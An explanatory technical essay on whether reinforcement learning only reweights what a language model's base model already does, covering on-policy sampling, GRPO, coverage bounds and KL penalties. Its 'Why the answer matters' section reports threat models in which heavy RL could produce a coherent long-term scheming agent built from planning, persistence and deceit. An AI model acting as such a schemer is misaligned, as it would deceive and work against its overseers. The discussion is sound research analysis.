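# On-policy sampling and KL proximity: what keeps a language model trained by reinforcement learning close to its base model

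## The claim that RL only reinforces what a model already does

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now use it as one of the last stages in building large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many researchers hold that this stage only makes a model do more often, or more reliably, what it could already do, and creates no new abilities. Whether they are right depends on how the training works and on what counts as something the model could already do.

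### From pretraining to RL

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To generate text, it draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Developers first pretrain the network by running it over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusting the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Predicting that token accurately can be demanding. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution, which the network needs the algorithm for multi-digit multiplication to continue accurately. Pretraining produces a model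 that continues documents, which is different from answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows a pretrained Llama model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to write about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token training to a smaller collection of responses written by people or other models. The network learns to produce similar responses, and so begins to behave like an assistant.

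In RL the training text comes from the model itself. One round goes like this:

1. The developer's software gives the model a prompt, for instance a mathematics problem.
2. The model samples one or more responses.
3. A scoring system gives each response a number, the reward.
4. An algorithm changes the weights so that responses with high rewards become more likely and responses with low rewards less likely.

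The next round uses the new weights. In RL from human feedback, the score comes from a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response by comparing its final answer with the known one or running the code, and usually returns 1 or 0.

GRPO, a common RL algorithm, samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each against the group's average. Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right responses score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The policy-gradient update then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Unlike in SFT, where the developer provides the responses, the model has to produce a correct response itself before training can strengthen it.

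### Policies, distances and learners

RL researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The current policy is π. The base model, π0, is the model at the start of RL. Some writers, including Marks and colleagues, use "base model" only for a network that has just been through pretraining. But RL often starts from a model that has already had SFT, and the difference matters when asking where an ability came from.

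Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from a fixed dataset or another model. Lambert notes that work on human preferences uses the term "on-policy" more loosely, to include responses from a slightly earlier version of the same model.

To say how far training has moved a policy, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

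KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The order of the two distributions matters. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The base model gives A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01, and RL brings them level at 0.5 each. Then

KL(π‖π0) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats,

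KL(π0‖π) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

The first number is larger because it averages over the new policy's outputs, half of which are B. If RL instead removes B altogether, KL(π‖π0) falls to about 0.01, while KL(π0‖π) becomes infinite because the base model sometimes writes B and the new policy never does. So KL(π‖π0) is high when RL makes one of the base model's rare behaviors common, and close to zero when RL removes one. Papers use the labels "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently for the two directions, so it is safer to write out the order.

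Many RL recipes build this distance into the objective. They maximise

E[reward] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where the second term is the KL penalty and β sets its weight. With a large β the policy stays close to the base model; with a small one it can go further in pursuit of reward. The model in the second slot, here π0, is the reference model.

The support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero.

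In-context learning is adaptation to a task using the prompt or earlier events in the same episode, without any change to the weights. (An episode is one complete run, from the prompt to the end; for a model that uses tools, it may contain many actions and their results.) A model that reads the meanings of three invented words and then uses them correctly has learned in context, and it loses what it learned once the text is gone. A learned learner is the procedure inside the trained network that does this kind of learning. Pretraining already supplies at least one, since pretrained models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. A learned learner found after RL is therefore new only if pretraining had not supplied it. An example would be a method for probing an unfamiliar environment and keeping track of what worked, if the pretrained network had no form of that method. A separate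 field, meta-reinforcement learning, aims to produce such procedures on purpose.

### The argument

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the claim its best-known wording in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, writing that the reasoning abilities of models after RLVR "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They meant this as a finding about current methods and called for longer training and more interaction with environments to get past the bound. Lambert describes a related view, the elicitation theory of post-training (the stages after pretraining), with an analogy from Formula 1. A team begins the year with a chassis and an engine, and can gain a lot of speed over the season by working on everything else.

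Neither of these shows that RL *could not* do more. Showing that requires an argument from how the training works. For the learned learner, the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. RL reinforces only responses that the model has sampled.
2. The samples come from a policy that starts as the base model.
3. A KL penalty, or an implicit bias of on-policy training, keeps the policy near that start.
4. A new learned learner lies far from the base model.

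Therefore RL only reweights what pretraining built: it changes how often existing behaviours occur and does not create others.

Premise 1 nearly describes the algorithm. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes RL as a local improvement procedure that changes behaviour in the states the current model reaches. If the model never opens a solution in a certain way, that opening never receives a reward. But the premise covers only what receives a reward. The same weights produce all responses, so an update that strengthens one response also shifts the probabilities of others that the model has not sampled.

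Premise 2 is exactly true at the first update but becomes less informative with each later one. After a thousand updates, the samples come from a policy that those updates have shaped, and an output that the base model would produce once in a million attempts may now appear once in a hundred. The first two premises therefore allow the policy to move far from the base model through many small updates, each starting where the last one ended.

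Premise 3 is meant to rule out that walk. Its explicit version is the KL penalty. Li and Liu (2026) base their case largely on this penalty in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They argue that under a strong penalty, RL mainly redistributes probability among kinds of response that the base model already produces. But the penalty is optional, and an argument that relied on it alone would not apply to a run without one. The premise therefore also has an implicit version. Lambert reports the thesis, called "RL's Razor", that among the many policies that solve a new task, on-policy methods tend towards those closest to the starting policy in KL divergence.

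Premise 4 is the weakest as it stands. Yue and colleagues write about reasoning patterns and solvable problems, and their conclusion does not by itself apply to learned learners. The premise also works only if "far" and "near" refer to the same distance. Premise 3 measures distance between distributions over responses to the training prompts. A new learning procedure is a change in how the network computes its responses, so asserting premise 4 requires showing that such a change must be large on that same measure.

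The conclusion also makes a smaller mistake about where the behaviour comes from. If developers fine-tuned the base model on a stronger model's worked solutions before RL, some of what RL reweights came from those solutions rather than pretraining. Li and Liu make a similar point about the usual contrast between SFT and RL. SFT can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced alone, and RL may only amplify existing behaviour, but we can't tell which of these happened just from knowing which method was used.

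### Three readings of "already does"

People who agree about all of this can still disagree about the claim, because "what a model already does" has at least three meanings.

On the most literal reading, a model already does anything to which it gives a non-zero probability. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that analyses based on support stress a limit of this kind, namely that on-policy RL cannot amplify a completion with zero probability. This is correct, but it excludes almost nothing for a language model. The network's last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, and the exponential of a finite number is never zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) observes that every finite response the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability. (Software that cuts off unlikely tokens during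 sampling can produce true zeros, but these come from the sampling settings, not the network.) Even a generator that picked tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 would give any particular 200-token proof a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. On this reading, the claim is true of every softmax model, including one with random weights, so it provides no information about RL.

A more useful reading counts only behaviour likely enough to appear in the number of samples someone actually draws. Li and Liu call the set of such behaviours the model's accessible support. They distinguish behaviours that ordinary sampling produces steadily, those in the tail that appear only with many attempts, and those behind a barrier, which require a run of improbable intermediate steps. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, uses a nearly equivalent concept, "effective full-solution support", and cautions that finite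 sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. Researchers usually test this reading with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct.

Saying that a behaviour is "within reach" of the base model is meaningful only for a stated number of samples, which may differ between evaluation and training. If one response succeeds with probability s, then at least one of n independent responses succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For s = 1/1,000, eight samples contain a success about 0.8% of the time, and 1,024 samples about 64% of the time. An evaluator who draws 1,024 samples would probably find the behaviour in the base model. A training run that draws eight responses per prompt would almost always miss it on any one prompt, but would produce about eighty successes over ten thousand prompts of equal difficulty.

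On the loosest reading, the claim means only that the model can already carry out each step of a solution when it doesn't have to put the steps together. Qu calls this "atomic primitive coverage". A model might compute the functions f and g reliably but almost never produce f(g(x)), a case Qu calls composition-limited. If the model can also reach the whole solution, RL only has to amplify it, and if the model lacks the parts, the task is acquisition-limited.

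Suppose that RL raises a model's success rate on f(g(x)) from one in ten million attempts to nine in ten. On the literal reading, the model already did this, because its success rate was not zero. The reading that concerns parts gives the same answer, because the base model already had both f and g. On the reading that concerns reach, RL has added something, because no realistic amount of sampling from the base model would have produced f(g(x)). Two researchers could therefore agree on all the facts about this run and still report opposite conclusions.

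The loosest reading is also weak, because anyone can save the claim by choosing smaller parts. Every proof consists of tokens that the base model has written before, so if tokens count as parts, this reading is as empty as the literal one. Qu's protocol guards against that by requiring researchers to fix the decomposition independently of the RL-trained model and to measure the parts before RL starts. The open dispute is therefore about reach and about parts whose size is specified in advance.

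### Why the answer matters

If RL only reweights behaviors the base model already has, then a trained agent's abilities, and anything like aims it may have, come mainly from earlier training. An evaluator could then, in principle, find out what RL might bring out by sampling the base model many times. If RL builds new procedures, that test can miss them, and the tasks and rewards used in RL do much more to shape what the agent does.

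Marks and colleagues develop the first possibility as it applies to a model's aims. In their account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and the later stages select and refine one, the Assistant. Dangerous behaviour should then have familiar causes, such as ambition or resentment, and researchers can use the pretraining text to study how the network represents those traits. They leave open how complete this account is, and in particular whether some goal-directed behaviour could arise outside any character.

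Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that it depends on the amount of training. He thinks relatively small amounts of RL draw out a persona that already exists in the base model, and in November 2025 he judged that the field was still largely at that stage. He thinks enough RL on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods would probably create coherent agents with long-term goals. In early 2024 he had estimated a 20 to 25% chance that this would be a catastrophic problem, compared with 10 to 15% for RL accidentally selecting a bad persona. Lambert makes a similar distinction for abilities. He expects the elicitation theory to hold for light training recipes but not for compute-intensive ones, and he notes that the RL for DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RLVR famous, used only about 5% as much compute as its pretraining.

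Hubinger's worry is about agents, not learned learners, and it depends on which reading of "already does" is true, but not on premise 4. If RL can only strengthen behaviour within reach of ordinary sampling, a coherent long-term schemer that never appears in the base model's samples should not appear after RL either. The loosest reading does not rule out such an agent, because planning, persistence and deceit all occur separately in the text that models learn from, and an agent that RL assembled from them would still count as something the model "already did".

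## How on-policy sampling limits what can be reinforced

The update formula implies that RL reinforces only responses the model has sampled. It also shows how many samples it takes to find a rare response and how slowly that response's probability grows afterwards.

### From a reward to a change in the weights

Take one prompt. Let r(y) be the reward for response y, and π(y) the probability that the current policy writes it. Training tries to raise the expected reward, J = Σ π(y) r(y). The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of ln π(y), so

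∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ln π(y) = E[r(y) ∇ln π(y)],

where the average runs over responses sampled from π. This is the policy gradient, and the algorithm that follows it directly is called REINFORCE. The training software samples some responses, computes for each one the direction in weight space that would make it more likely, multiplies that direction by the reward and averages the results. It doesn't need to know how the checker arrived at the reward. But each response counts in proportion to π(y), so one that the policy almost never writes adds almost nothing to the average, however good it is.

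GRPO replaces each response's raw reward with the difference between that reward and its group's average. The version in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. The update raises the log-probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in responses with a negative one.

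Suppose one of sixteen responses is correct. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct response gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a clumsy aside in the correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

Subtracting the mean reward reduces noise without changing the direction of the expected update, because ∇ln π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own samples (probabilities must sum to one). It also means that a group in which every response got the same reward contributes nothing. If all sixteen responses fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all sixteen succeed, because each reward equals the mean. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang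 and colleagues, 2026) calls these "zero-advantage groups". A KL penalty, if the run has one, still acts on such a group, but it only pulls the policy towards the reference model.

### How often a rare success turns up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G independent attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − (1−p)ᴳ − pᴳ. When G = 16, this happens in nearly every group if p = 0.5, in about one group in 625 if p = 0.0001, and in about one in 62,500 if p = 0.000001.

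If each update uses 128 problems of equal difficulty and samples 16 responses to each, it produces 2,048 responses. At p = 0.0001, a success would appear about once in five updates, and at p = 0.000001, about once in 490. Larger groups don't help much. Raising G from 16 to 1,024 puts a success in about one group in ten at p = 0.0001, but each group then takes 64 times as much compute to generate. With either group size, the run needs about 1/p attempts per success.

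*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows something like this with real models trained to produce a target quote under a standard sparse reward. Qwen2-7B produced the quote in about 3.5% of samples before RL, made no progress for 40 steps, and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The paper treats this as a strict threshold for sparse-reward RL, but the comparison can't establish one because the models also differ in size and generation. The starting rate clearly mattered, but at 0.5%, about one in thirteen groups of sixteen samples would contain a success, so the rarity of successes would not by itself predict total failure.

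### How slowly a rare success grows

Even if the policy gradient were exact, with no sampling noise, the probability of a rare success would still grow slowly. The smallest possible example shows why.

Let the policy choose between success and failure using a softmax over two scores, s and f, so that p = eˢ / (eˢ + eᶠ). With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward is just p. Its derivative is p(1−p) with respect to s and −p(1−p) with respect to f. If training follows the gradient continuously, the gap s − f therefore widens at a rate of 2p(1−p). Each unit of widening raises p by p(1−p), which gives

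dp/dt = 2p²(1−p)².

While p is small, this is about 2p². One factor of p appears because successes are a small part of the average. The other comes from the softmax, where a given rise in the score multiplies the probability, so a modest rise leaves a tiny probability tiny. Solving the equation shows that p takes about 1/(2p₀) units of time to rise from p₀ to one half. The first doubling takes half of that time.

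Dividing by the standard deviation speeds up the climb. In a very large group the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so the growth rate becomes 2[p(1−p)]^(3/2) and the climb takes time of about 1/√p₀. The natural gradient is faster still. It measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, while the ordinary gradient uses how much the scores change. This gives dp/dt = p(1−p) and a climb time of about ln(1/p₀).

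| Update, with exact gradients | Growth while p is small | Time to reach ½ from p₀ = 0.0001 | Time to reach ½ from p₀ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 2p² | about 5,000 | about 500,000 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | 2p^(3/2) | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Natural gradient | p | about 9 | about 14 |

(The unit of time depends on the step size, which differs between methods, so the useful comparison is along each row.)

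The middle row underestimates how long GRPO takes in practice. With groups of sixteen and p far below 1/16, almost every group that has any success has exactly one, and that success gets an advantage of 3.87 whether p is one in a thousand or one in a million. Dividing by the standard deviation then speeds up growth by a constant factor of about four, so the time is again proportional to 1/p₀ until successes become common enough to appear in most groups. Starting from p₀ = 0.0001, the time is about 1,300 units instead of 100.

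GRPO also usually clips its updates. Each batch is reused for several small steps, and clipping limits how far a token's probability can rise above its value under the policy that generated the batch. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, the new probability is at most 1 + ε times the old one. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, or from 0.0001 to 0.00012. These increases compound, so 47 maximum increases would take a token from 0.0001 to above 0.5, but each one requires a fresh batch that contains the token in a successful response.

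*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses mirror descent, a method that in each round multiplies the probability of every response by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If each round is computed exactly, expected reward after t rounds falls short of the optimum by at most ln(C)/(ηt), where η is the step size and C is the average number of attempts the base model needs to produce an optimal response. The number of rounds needed to reach a given shortfall therefore grows at most logarithmically with C. For a version of PPO (the algorithm that GRPO simplifies) that estimates each round from samples, the paper's bound on the total number of samples is proportional to C.

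With more than two possible responses, a rare one can become less likely before it becomes more likely. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three options and exact gradients. When the starting probabilities are 0.05 for the best option, 0.01 for the second best and 0.94 for the worst, the policy is close to optimal after 100 iterations. When the best option starts at 0.01 and the second best at 0.05, the policy first moves towards the second best and takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. Each option's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. The second-best option's score grows faster because it starts out more likely, and this raises the average and shrinks the best option's advantage. The delay can be much longer with a long chain of decisions. *Softmax Policy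 Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a case in which the best action's score keeps falling through a long initial stage.

Huang and colleagues show that training can make the best response rare even if the base model often gives it. In their single-prompt example, the base model needs at most six attempts on average to give the best response. Under REINFORCE, the expected reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best response first falls to an exponentially small value, and recovering takes exponentially many steps. They call this coverage collapse. It happens even with exact gradients, and a KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent it. But it depends on some responses earning rewards between 0 and 1. If a single prompt has only 1-or-0 rewards, the expected reward is the probability of success, so one can't rise while the other falls.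 With many prompts, training could still make success more likely on some and less likely on others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

### Coverage and the cost of exploration

Theorists use the term coverage for how readily a model produces good responses. Huang and colleagues measure it by the number of attempts the model needs to produce an optimal response, averaged over prompts. If a model needs 4 attempts on one prompt and 1,000 on another, the average is 502, so hard prompts dominate it.

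The central result on what coverage costs comes from Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*. They consider RL with a KL penalty of weight β and compare the base model with the policy that is optimal under that objective. Their coverage coefficient, C_cov, is the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any response. If it makes a one-in-a-million response nearly certain, C_cov is about a million. They prove that, on the hardest problems in their framework, any algorithm must draw a number of samples of at least the order of

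min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)},

where R_max is the highest possible reward. The only alternative is to ask for the rewards of a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. The second term is there because the KL penalty itself limits how far the optimum can raise any response. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is a factor of about 22,000.

In the proof, one high-reward response is hidden among very many. An algorithm can find it by sampling from the base model, which takes about C_cov draws. It can also try other settings of the weights until one makes the response likely. In a space of many dimensions, nearly all settings leave the response unlikely, so this search takes exponentially many tries.

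The bound applies to computation, not to the amount of reward data. Foster and colleagues state that an algorithm can need few rewards even if coverage is poor. In their setting, the reward depends on a limited number of features that responses share, so the rewards of a few well-chosen responses provide information about all the others. An algorithm could in principle learn what a good response looks like from modest data and still have no computationally efficient way to produce one. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few rewards, and the number of samples it draws grows polynomially with C_cov.

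*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) treats the bound as evidence of a ceiling on current RL, because either the base model already covers the answer or training has to find it by brute-force search, which takes exponentially many samples. "Ceiling" is stronger than the theorem, which gives the number of samples needed in the worst case. That number is prohibitive for a response with probability 10⁻³⁰ but feasible for one with probability 10⁻⁵.

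*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes how many reward checks are needed to learn the one correct sequence among responses of N tokens, with k choices at each position. If the base model gives that sequence probability α, a variant of policy gradient can make it nearly certain with a number of checks that grows as 1/α. If the base model does little better than guessing uniformly, the number is of the order of kᴺ. The paper also proves lower bounds that match these figures up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem of this type when the checker scores only finished responses. The paper describes the second case as going beyond the base model's "support", but the correct sequence still has a nonzero probability, which is exponentially small in N and so makes the sequence very unlikely to be sampled when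 N is large.

They pretrained a small linear model on prompts from 32 clusters, with responses 128 tokens long, and then ran on-policy RL. For four of the clusters, the pretrained model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹². They sampled about four million responses during RL, about 128,000 per cluster. With a reward for finished responses only, these four clusters stayed at zero, while clusters that started with a higher probability improved.

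### The sampling policy moves

A bound stated in terms of the base model is useful only while the policy still resembles that model. Huang and colleagues point out that REINFORCE learns from the current policy's samples, so the current policy's coverage determines how fast REINFORCE converges.

Suppose a model checks its own work in one response out of 100, and one check in 1,000 leads it to find and repair a particular kind of error. The repair then occurs in one response out of 100,000, or about one in 6,250 groups of sixteen responses. Now suppose checking earns reward for other reasons, such as catching slips in arithmetic, and RL raises it to 90% of responses. The repair now appears in about one group in 70, even though it has never been rewarded. An evaluator who had measured only the base model would have overestimated the number of samples needed to learn the repair by a factor of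 90.

This works only if the first step brings a reward of its own. If checking had raised the reward only through the rare repair, RL would not have made it common. The policy can also move the wrong way, as in coverage collapse. Huang and colleagues show that regularly replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest policy guards against this. If training solves each stage accurately enough, then on most prompts every later policy produces optimal responses at least half as often as the base model did.

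### Updates change responses nobody sampled

The two-score calculation gave success a score of its own. In a neural network, all responses depend on the same weights. After a small step of size α on a sampled response y with advantage A, the log-probability of any other response z changes by approximately

α · A · ⟨∇ln π(y), ∇ln π(z)⟩.

The brackets denote the inner product of two gradients. It is positive when the weight changes that make y more likely also make z more likely. So if RL reinforces a method of solving easy problems, and the network uses the same weights to apply that method to hard ones, the success rate on hard problems can rise even while every group sampled on them still fails. The inner product can also be zero or negative, in which case the success rate on hard problems stays the same or falls.

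The theory does little to settle how large this effect is in a language model. Huang and colleagues, like Foster and colleagues, analyse models in which training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features. In these models, learning does transfer between prompts, but only along features that pretraining supplied. The experiment by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu shows how weak the transfer can be, since four of the 32 clusters stayed stuck even though the same model succeeded on others. This is largely because the clusters sit around mutually perpendicular vectors, so the weights that link a prompt to its response in one cluster have little effect in another. The clusters mainly share the weights that relate each token to the one before it. Mathematics problems that need the same technique presumably overlap much more.

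### Partial reward turns a leap into steps

Suppose a solution requires eight choices in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. If the checker rewards only the complete solution, the first success takes about 10⁸ attempts on average. If it also rewards each correct stage, the model needs about ten attempts to get the first choice right. Once training has made that choice reliable, the model needs about ten more to get the second right. Repeating this for all eight choices takes about 80 attempts.

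The figure of 80 counts only first successes. Making each choice reliable takes more samples and updates. The figure also holds only if the checker can recognise a correct stage when the rest of the solution is still missing.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a result of the same form for process rewards, which score a response as the model writes it. With k choices at each of N positions, the number of reward checks falls from the order of kᴺ to the order of N·k, ignoring factors common to both. For k = 10 and N = 8, that is a drop from 10⁸ to 80. Their algorithm tries tokens at each position until the checker accepts one, then moves to the next. The base model therefore only needs to give reasonable probability to the next correct token after a correct beginning, which is a much weaker requirement than giving reasonable probability to the whole response. In their experiment, process rewards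 raised the average probability of a correct response in the four clusters where rewards for finished responses had not. Foster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for token-by-token exploration, under an extra assumption about the form of the optimal policy.

These proofs assume accurate intermediate rewards. If a checker gives partial credit to a plausible dead end, a more common second-best choice draws the policy away from the best one, as in the three-option example. A developer can also make success more frequent without scoring intermediate stages. Cai and colleagues, for example, add a few worked solutions from a teacher model.

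### When a cost becomes an impossibility

In a softmax model with finite scores, the update does not permanently rule out any response. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves that, in problems with a single choice and a single reward, the policy under a closely related training method converges to the best option from any finite starting scores. It also finds that data from a policy other than the current one can speed up convergence under certain conditions. A response is permanently ruled out only if its probability is exactly zero, for example because of a sampling cut-off, and updates on other responses never raise it. But the cut-off applies to the current scores, so a token it excludes now can return if an update on other responses raises its score.

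A practical impossibility, where the expected number of attempts exceeds any budget, requires all of the following:

- The base model's probability of success is far below one over the number of attempts the run can afford.
- The reward depends only on the finished response, so partial progress earns nothing.
- No other behaviour that RL rewards makes success more likely along the way, either as a step towards it or through shared weights.
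- Every sample comes from the policy itself, starting at the prompt, with no hints, demonstrations or restarts from a partial solution.

*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) examines the last of these conditions by varying a learner's access to the model. For learners that cannot reset generation, its results agree with the coverage bounds. But it concludes that the reach of on-policy sampling limits only these learners and is not "a universal law of post-training".

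The third condition is the hardest to check because it depends on how a particular network represents a particular skill. The lower bounds do not show that it holds for a given network, since their proofs use features and a hidden response chosen so that nothing else the learner tries gives it an efficient route to the answer. The bounds establish that no algorithm with the same access can guarantee efficient success on every problem. Showing that a given language model cannot acquire a given skill through RL would require showing that the skill resembles that hidden response, with no easier and separately rewarded behaviour leading towards it.

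## What a KL penalty does and does not hold in place

Sampling determines which responses RL can find, and a KL penalty sets a limit on how far training should raise their probability. This limit depends on the penalty coefficient β, and it is loose at the values developers commonly use.

### The optimum under a penalty

For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π0(y)].

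To find the best policy, multiply each response's base probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π0(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

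*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. The larger β is, the weaker the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring responses, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With it, two responses that earn the same reward keep the relative frequency they had in the base model, which is why Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving fluency and diversity. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories, so the result also covers agents that act over many steps.

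The optimal policy under a KL penalty is a posterior with the base model π0 as its prior. This seems to support the claim that RL only reweights, since a posterior redistributes what was in the prior. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the strict version of this claim, that KL(π‖π0) is finite only if π gives zero probability to every response that has zero probability under π0. But a softmax model gives no response a probability of exactly zero, so how much RL can change the model depends on how large the factor exp(r/β) can get.

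### How much β permits

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the optimal policy multiplies the base model's odds of success by exp(1/β). If the base model succeeds with probability 0.0001, its odds are about 1 to 10,000. With β = 0.2, the factor is 148 and the optimal success rate is about 1.5%. The optimal success rate rises to about 69% with β = 0.1 and nearly 100% with β = 0.05.

| β | Factor on the odds of success | Optimal success rate from p = 0.0001 | Base probability that the optimum raises to ½ |
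|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.0067 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 69% | 0.000045 |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁸ | 99.998% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.04 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | over 99.9999% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | over 99.9999% | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common KL coefficient in RLVR. At that setting, the optimal policy would succeed half the time on a problem that the base model solves once in 70 billion attempts. A run that samples 2,048 responses per update would need about 35 million updates to sample one success. The run would therefore almost certainly never produce the behaviour, even though the penalty allows it.

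The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. GRPO changes that scale when it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of sixteen responses with one success, the division makes each advantage about four times as large but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the effective β for that group is about a quarter of the stated value.

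*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* measured how changes to the training recipe shifted the threshold for learning in small models. With both a penalty of β = 1 and a divided advantage, the threshold was about where it was with neither. That result fits the arithmetic, though the fitted curve failed to predict results for learning rates and model sizes outside the range it was fitted to.

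### The price of a rare success

As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on success. One could sample from this policy by drawing responses from the base model and discarding every failure. Its KL divergence from the base model is easy to work out. If the base model succeeds with probability p, conditioning multiplies the probability of each successful response by 1/p, so the logarithm of the ratio is the same for all of them and

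KL(π‖π0) = ln(1/p).

For p = 0.0001 this is 9.2 nats. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every other policy that always succeeds is farther from the base model.

The KL divergence needed for a policy to always succeed grows slowly as successes get rarer under the base model. It is 13.8 nats for a success with probability one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion, or 2.3 more nats for each factor of ten. But the number of samples needed to find a success rises tenfold each time. A policy can therefore be close to the base model in KL divergence and still be impractical to find by search.

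Over a long response, a KL that looks negligible per token is enough to turn a one-in-10,000 behaviour into one that occurs every time. This change takes 9.2 nats in total, or about 0.002 nats per token over a 5,000-token response. Shifting a 50:50 choice between two tokens to 53:47 produces about the same KL as that per-token average.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations commonly subtract a penalty at each token, equal to β times the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and usually add the reward only at the end of the response. On average, these penalties add up to β times the KL of the whole response. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) therefore advise developers to consider the total KL rather than the KL per token.

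If the base model succeeds with probability p, a policy that always succeeds has a KL of exactly ln(1/p) only if it keeps the base model's mix of successful responses. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* splits the KL into one part for the change in how often each class of outcome occurs and another for changes within each class. If RL makes the model always use one method that accounted for 1% of the base model's successes, the second part adds ln(100) = 4.6 nats, raising the total from 9.2 to 13.8. A policy that optimally balances reward against the KL penalty would avoid this increase, since all successes earn the same reward.

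A real network may not be able to represent the ideal policy, and Dymetman argues that a small β then pushes training towards a few successful outputs. His example has five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps nearly the base model's mix of correct answers. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The second policy is 0.78 nats further from the base model, but it scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064, because its five extra points of accuracy then outweigh its larger KL penalty. The penalty therefore fails to preserve diversity in this example, although the ideal policy would preserve it.

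### The penalty as GRPO computes it

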